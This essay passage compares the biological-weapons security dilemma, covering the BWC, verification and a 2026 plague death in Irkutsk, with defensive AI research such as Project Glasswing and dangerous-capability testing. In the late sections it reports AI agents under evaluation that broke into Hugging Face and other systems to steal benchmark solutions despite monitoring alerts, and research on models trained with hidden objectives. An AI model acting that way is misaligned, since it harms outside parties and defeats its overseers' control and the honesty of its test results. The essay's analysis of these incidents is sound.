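Cross and Carus doubt that the security dilemma explains much about biological weapons. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since the start of the 20th century. Seven countries pursued them between the world wars, and the number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s. The US government now says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and it is less definite about Iran and China. Even if all four are counted, the total is historically low, even though biotechnology has advanced enormously and American biodefense spending has grown many times over.

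Their main explanation is that the weapons are not very useful. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have learned how to spread disease agents on a large scale. Apart from Japan's attacks in China, countries have seldom used biological weapons in war, and with little or no result. Countries also rarely stockpile them, so a government cannot tell whether it has matched its rival, as it could with battleships or missiles. Because owners must keep the weapons secret, the weapons also do not deter anyone.

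Internal politics explains much of the rest. Scientists such as Paul Fildes in Britain and Wouter Basson in South Africa pressed for programmes, and such advocates often had only a vague idea of the military use. In some countries the security services wanted poisons to kill dissidents or guerrillas. Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against insurgents, and a foreign rival's vaccine laboratory would have been irrelevant to that decision.

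The point about usefulness is the strongest objection to Koblentz, and it fits his own view that biological weapons make poor deterrents.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Cross and Carus reason that if the dilemma were real, Russia's accusations should have frightened other countries into arming, and none did. But they also say that most of the world rejected the accusations, so the episode is a poor test of what credible accusations would do. They also argue that past arms races involved weapons that rivals could see, whereas biological weapons programmes are secret. In Koblentz's account, however, the trigger is biodefense, much of which is visible. Cross and Carus also concede that fear of a rival's biological weapons did motivate some programmes, especially before the BWC took effect in 1975.

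Secrecy limits what either side of this debate can prove. Only the United States and Egypt ever disclosed a biological weapons capability while they had one. For most programmes, outsiders do not know who made the decision or what intelligence they had seen. Even the Soviet Union's plans for using its weapons on a battlefield remain so obscure that historians question whether it had any. Cross and Carus infer that nobody can say with confidence that countries armed in response to their rivals, but by the same reasoning nobody can confidently rule it out. If a government once misread an American laboratory and started a small programme, the evidence is probably in a closed archive, and the programme may be missing from the count.

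### A death in Irkutsk

Secrecy also makes it easy to treat a real or suspected accident as evidence of intent. On the night of 1–2 October 2026, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of pneumonia. The authorities isolated about 200 of her contacts, and reports spread that she had caught plague at work. Pro-government outlets quickly deleted those reports, according to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026). The public health agency said the cause was unknown.

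The regional governor later said that the employee who died had caught the pneumonia outside the institute, that there had been no laboratory accident and that her contacts were healthy, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces 'all-clear' following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). In mid-October, health officials abroad were still waiting for answers, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026).

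Nobody has established that an accident happened, but within about a week Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over plague pathogen bioweapon research* (2026) was discussing weapons. The institutes' history made it easy to make that connection. They have prevented outbreaks for decades but also supported the Soviet weapons programme, a biodefense expert told Young (*Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, 2026).

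The death should hardly change anyone's estimate of Russian intentions. Plague occurs naturally in the region, so a public health institute there has good reason to study it, and its staff could catch it even if no one wanted a weapon. Official evasiveness is only slightly more informative. Russia's rulers have long met outbreaks with secrecy, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Kremlin's problem with plague is nothing new* (2026), and the Soviet Union published little even about defensive research that the BWC allowed.

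In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. Other governments therefore have little reason to accept a Russian denial without evidence. The American reaction to the suspected leak in Irkutsk was still fairly restrained. Akiva reports in *What To Know About Russia's Anti-Plague Institute Suspected Of Plague Leak* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he did not think it was "cause for alarm".

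### Stronger defences, shared and open

Koblentz wants countries to strengthen their defences, share them and make them transparent. Stronger defences reduce what an attacker can gain. Sharing matters because a vaccine that only one army has could also protect that army while it used the disease as a weapon. A rival that has the vaccine too has much less reason to fear such an attack. Transparency helps outsiders tell defensive work from offensive work.

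Openness did not stop Russia from making an accusation over American assistance to Ukraine, even though the assistance was shared defence and the United States had described it publicly. Openness can only reassure a government that wants to know the truth. It may still help with other countries, which had good grounds for rejecting Russia's complaint in 2022.

Some evidence suggests that visiting a rival's laboratories can change the mind of someone who sincerely suspects a weapons programme. Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and, by his own account, came home convinced that the United States had no offensive programme. This is one man's testimony, given after he moved to America, but he had spent years assuming that the programme existed.

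The BWC's main tool for openness is its confidence-building measures, yearly declarations that members agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991. They cover laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. Nobody checks them, and in the early 2020s only about half of the members filed one. The Soviet Union submitted declarations while hiding its weapons programme, and the United States left out its secret projects. A rival therefore has reason to discount even an honest declaration.

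The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have gone further, with compulsory declarations, visits by international inspectors and investigations of suspected violations. Cross and Carus are sceptical of this approach. They expect that inspections would have to be highly intrusive and expensive because of the overlap with civilian research, and might still miss violations.

Inspections that cannot reliably catch cheats may still reassure. Take the invented rival who put the chance of offensive intent at 25% after discovering a secret production test. Suppose the state now invites inspectors, and the rival thinks that a defensive state would do this 80% of the time and an offensive state 40%. The revised probability is

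0.25 × 0.40 / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.80) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%.

If an offensive state could move its weapons work elsewhere and invite inspectors as readily as a defensive state would, the figure would stay at 25%. How much a visit reveals depends on how hard it is to hide weapons work from inspectors.

### What openness costs

Gaps in biological defences are especially easy to exploit. Koblentz notes that the open literature discusses some thirty pathogens as suitable for mass-casualty weapons, while most defences work against only one agent. An attacker who knew which vaccines a country held and which pathogens its detectors missed could choose a pathogen those defences didn't cover. Companies worry instead that inspectors in a drug factory might learn about production methods that competitors would pay for.

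Governments can reduce both drawbacks of openness. They can disclose a project's existence, its purpose and who reviewed its legality, while keeping the results secret. The United States could have done this with its replica bomb and its Nevada plant without helping an attacker much. Inspectors can agree to limits on what they see at companies, as they already do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But whatever the limit, a suspicious rival can still imagine that weapons work is happening out of sight.

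BWC members are still arguing about such arrangements. In December 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the treaty, including through verification and transparency, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It missed that date, and Pandora Report listed its ninth session for August 2026. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC, using AI for verification, a change from the US position in 2001. In late 2026 the treaty still had no verification system. The working group decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia or the United States, can block a proposal. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

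## Does the same dilemma apply to defensive AI research?

Companies and governments use AI to find weak points in software before attackers do. They also test new AI models for dangerous abilities and study how to keep models under control. Some of this work needs the same models and skills as an attack, so a rival could mistake it for offensive work, as Koblentz fears rivals may do with biodefense. The parallel is closest for finding software flaws, but it is imperfect even there because a government can already assume that its main rivals have cyber weapons.

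### Who compares what

Koblentz's argument is about biology. He came closest to AI in a 2013 article with Brian Mazanec that compared biological and cyber weapons. According to the abstract, which appears in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), cyber security could learn from the long experience with biological weapons, for example about building international norms. Koblentz also gave a talk on the subject. According to *Viral Warfare*, a blog post about the talk by Teel, a student, he named four traits that the two kinds of weapon share: the technology is multiuse, the attacker has the advantage, victims struggle to identify the attacker, and governments develop the weapons in secret. If he is right about the attacker's advantage and the multiuse technology, cyber weapons belong in the same "doubly dangerous" cell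 of Jervis's table as biological weapons.

Alex Ray's *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies that table to AI. Ray treats AI capabilities, the ability to take strategically powerful actions with AI, as offence. AI safety, meaning that the systems people use do not threaten a catastrophe, counts as defence. The offence-defence balance then depends on whether an organisation gains more by investing heavily in capabilities or in safety, and distinguishability depends on whether outsiders can tell which it has chosen. Ray thinks that organisations gain more from capabilities and that outsiders cannot tell which they have chosen, which is the doubly dangerous situation.

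Ray held this view lightly, called the analogy weak and doubted that it offered much strategic insight. One difficulty was imagining how safety work could give an organisation a real advantage, since one that only seems safe may also attract recruits, partners and public support. A bigger problem with the analogy is that defence, for Jervis, protects a state from its rival, whereas safety research mostly protects a developer and everyone else from the developer's own models. The difficulty of telling the two kinds of work apart does carry over to AI, and this point interested Ray most.

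The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how defensive AI can also help attackers. A model that finds software flaws quickly can help an attacker exploit them or a defender repair them first, so the report says it is uncertain which side benefits more. None of the works discussed here fully compares defensive AI research with biodefense, including *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which gives the most developed argument about states and advanced AI.

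### A race that neither state wants

Katzke and Futerman ask whether the United States and China must race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. A state that wants only to be safe might then race out of fear. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government thinks these outcomes are equally bad, it will build one.

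They argue that both states would do better to hold back, because a race could also lead to war or destroy democracy at home. They call the situation a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

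Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if

10q > 1 + q, so q > 1/9 ≈ 11%.

With these payoffs, even inspections that are far from perfect could persuade both sides to hold back. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff a state expects from winning alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the state would have to be more than 50% sure of its rival's restraint. If it were more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. So Katzke and Futerman's optimism is justified only if governments believe that even the winner of a race would do badly.

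Inspections also create a problem that Katzke and Futerman call the "transparency-security tradeoff", an idea they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. This balance is hardest to strike when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would take enormous data centres that other states could see. A modern biological weapons programme could operate without any such visible sign.

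That contrast may be less sharp than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A satellite can show how big a data centre is but not what runs inside it, and the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them to ordinary customers. They concede that more efficient methods, or training spread across many sites, would make a project harder to spot. The danger they describe also differs from Koblentz's, since it comes from states competing for a decisive weapon rather than misreading each other's defences.

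### Finding software flaws in order to fix them

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had worked out how to exploit many of them. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other organisations joined at launch, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access.

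Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, and that the hard part had become checking, reporting and repairing them. The following month, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

An outsider who watches a team search software for flaws cannot tell what the team will do with them. A defender will afterwards report the flaws to the software's maintainers, who publish a repair, while an attacker will keep them secret. Anthropic reported the flaws it described in three widely used programs, and the maintainers fixed them. Anyone can check a published repair, so it is better evidence of defensive intent than a vaccine laboratory is. It is still incomplete evidence, because a team could report most of the flaws it finds and keep a few secret.

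For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies a document without revealing its contents. When the company later releases the details, outsiders can check whether they match the hash. This eases the conflict between openness and security, but only for the flaws the company chose to list.

The main accident risk is theft. A collection of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker, and so would the model itself. As with dangerous pathogens, the risk grows with the number of people who have access.

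### How Glasswing looks from China

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and no Chinese company joined Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects Chinese reactions from April. In it, analysts at the consulting firm IDC complain that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies rely on much of the same software as Glasswing's partners. The partners hear about flaws early, while Chinese firms must find them without help. Other reactions were friendlier. An anonymous Chinese security researcher thought it made sense to let big companies strengthen their defences first.

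Anthropic's announcement gave a suspicious government grounds for concern. The company said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. It also named only a dozen of the organisations with access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that one of the unnamed users was the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. Most other users were checking their own systems, but outsiders did not know what the agency was doing with the model.

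In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*). It was unclear whether any live operation had used the model (TechRepublic, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). Parts of the agency then lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

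By August, Chinese officials privately feared that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive weapon, and they resented being denied even ordinary use of it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a growing danger to Chinese infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

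Chinese companies were meanwhile presenting their own AI agents for finding flaws and simulating break-ins. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360 Group, compared Mythos to an atomic weapon, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). The unsigned article describes the Chinese products as a way to keep up with Mythos. Zhou sells security software, so he has a commercial reason to talk up the threat.

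This case may not meet all three conditions for a security dilemma. Glasswing's stated work was defensive, and the Chinese fear looks at least partly sincere, since officials also expressed it in private. But if the Financial Times was right that an American spy agency was using the same model for attack, Chinese officials did not misread a purely defensive tool, and the situation was closer to an ordinary arms race.

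It is also doubtful that Glasswing caused the Chinese response. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries. Commercial competition would push Chinese firms to build better models anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who wrote in September that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was talking about rival companies and the loss of his career, and did not mention American hackers.

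### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is the closest AI equivalent of threat assessment research. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try, and they learn things an attacker would also like to know. For biological weapons, researchers often measure how much a model helps with similar but harmless tasks, partly because a realistic study might breach the BWC, according to Bengio and colleagues. The Pentagon took a similar approach when its Nevada plant made harmless substitutes for anthrax.

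Outsiders can judge these tests better when the tests lead to visible precautions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A state that tests a model in secret and announces nothing gives its rivals no such evidence.

In defensive AI research, accidents are a bigger worry than misunderstanding. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company reported that the agents had acted on their own to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues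 had written that they knew of no real-world cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and the agents had also entered other outside parties' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. It wants companies to keep systematic records and let independent researchers examine the worst cases, The Decoder reported. Gronvall similarly asked biological laboratories to share reports of their mistakes.

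The break-in suggests that an AI accident could be mistaken for a deliberate attack, which rarely happens with laboratory leaks. An escaped pathogen usually infects people near the laboratory first, but an AI agent can enter a computer on another continent. If the next victim is a foreign ministry, its government will have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. Accidents could then add to the suspicion behind the security dilemma, whereas in biology the two problems are mostly separate.

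### Research on making models safe

Other research aims to make models follow instructions, reveal when they are deceiving people, or stay inside the systems developers put them in. A rival has the least reason to fear this work. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to stop agents from escaping, American companies could copy it, and everyone would be safer from accidents in either country.

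Even so, safety and capability are hard to separate, as Ray suspected. A general will not want a hacking agent that might attack the wrong country, so better control could make AI more useful as a weapon. A few experiments also resemble threat assessment. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which scientists trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, to learn whether someone could tamper with a model this way. Such experiments create a small version of the problem, though a deliberately flawed model kept in a well-isolated test carries little risk.

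### Where AI and biology differ

In biology, rivals look for signs of a weapons programme that the BWC bans, but no comparable treaty covers AI. A rival that already assumes the United States has cyber weapons learns little about American intentions from another ambiguous project, though it may learn a good deal about American abilities. Glasswing, for example, publicly showed how strong Mythos was. Rivals can therefore become more alarmed even when they have no doubts about intent. Without a treaty, states also have no yearly declarations to compare and no agreed procedure for complaints. According to Teel, Koblentz suggested in his 2013 talk an agreement on cyber weapons modelled on the BWC, with a norm against attacking civilians, infrastructure and financial systems.

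Companies do most of the work on advanced AI, which makes a state's intentions harder to read. Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's tools while the Pentagon argued in court that they threatened national security. A Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder who controlled Anthropic's Mythos model. A company can publish more than a defence ministry would, but it has trade secrets to protect and does not decide how a government customer uses its model.

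Defence can also move much faster in software, where developers can sometimes repair a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes years. And a repair to open-source software protects a hospital in Shanghai as well as one in Chicago. This only partly answers the IDC analysts, because users have to install the repair, and publishing it can show attackers where to look in systems that still lack it.

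### Should defenders move faster?

Anthropic argues that others will soon have the same abilities, so defenders should use the time they have to accelerate defensive technology. Bengio and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. AI might also help rewrite old programs to make them more secure. Broad restrictions could slow defenders more than attackers, who can run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

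The objection is that defence and offence often advance together. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic did not train for some of Mythos's hacking skill, which came from general improvement, so the company had no purely defensive version to build. Defenders are also slower to adopt new tools, because a power company, for example, needs to know that an AI agent will not break its systems, whereas a criminal can tolerate many failures.

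Early evidence slightly favours the optimists. By mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels without a matching rise in attacks, according to Martin. But victims may not have noticed the most skilful intrusions, and attackers are learning too. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

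Sharing repairs would reassure rivals more than fast repairs alone. It does not require sharing the model, just as a government can give other countries a vaccine without giving them the pathogen. Anthropic and its partners could, for example, warn Chinese software maintainers about flaws as early as they warn American maintainers. But an agency like the NSA may want some of those flaws to stay unfixed.
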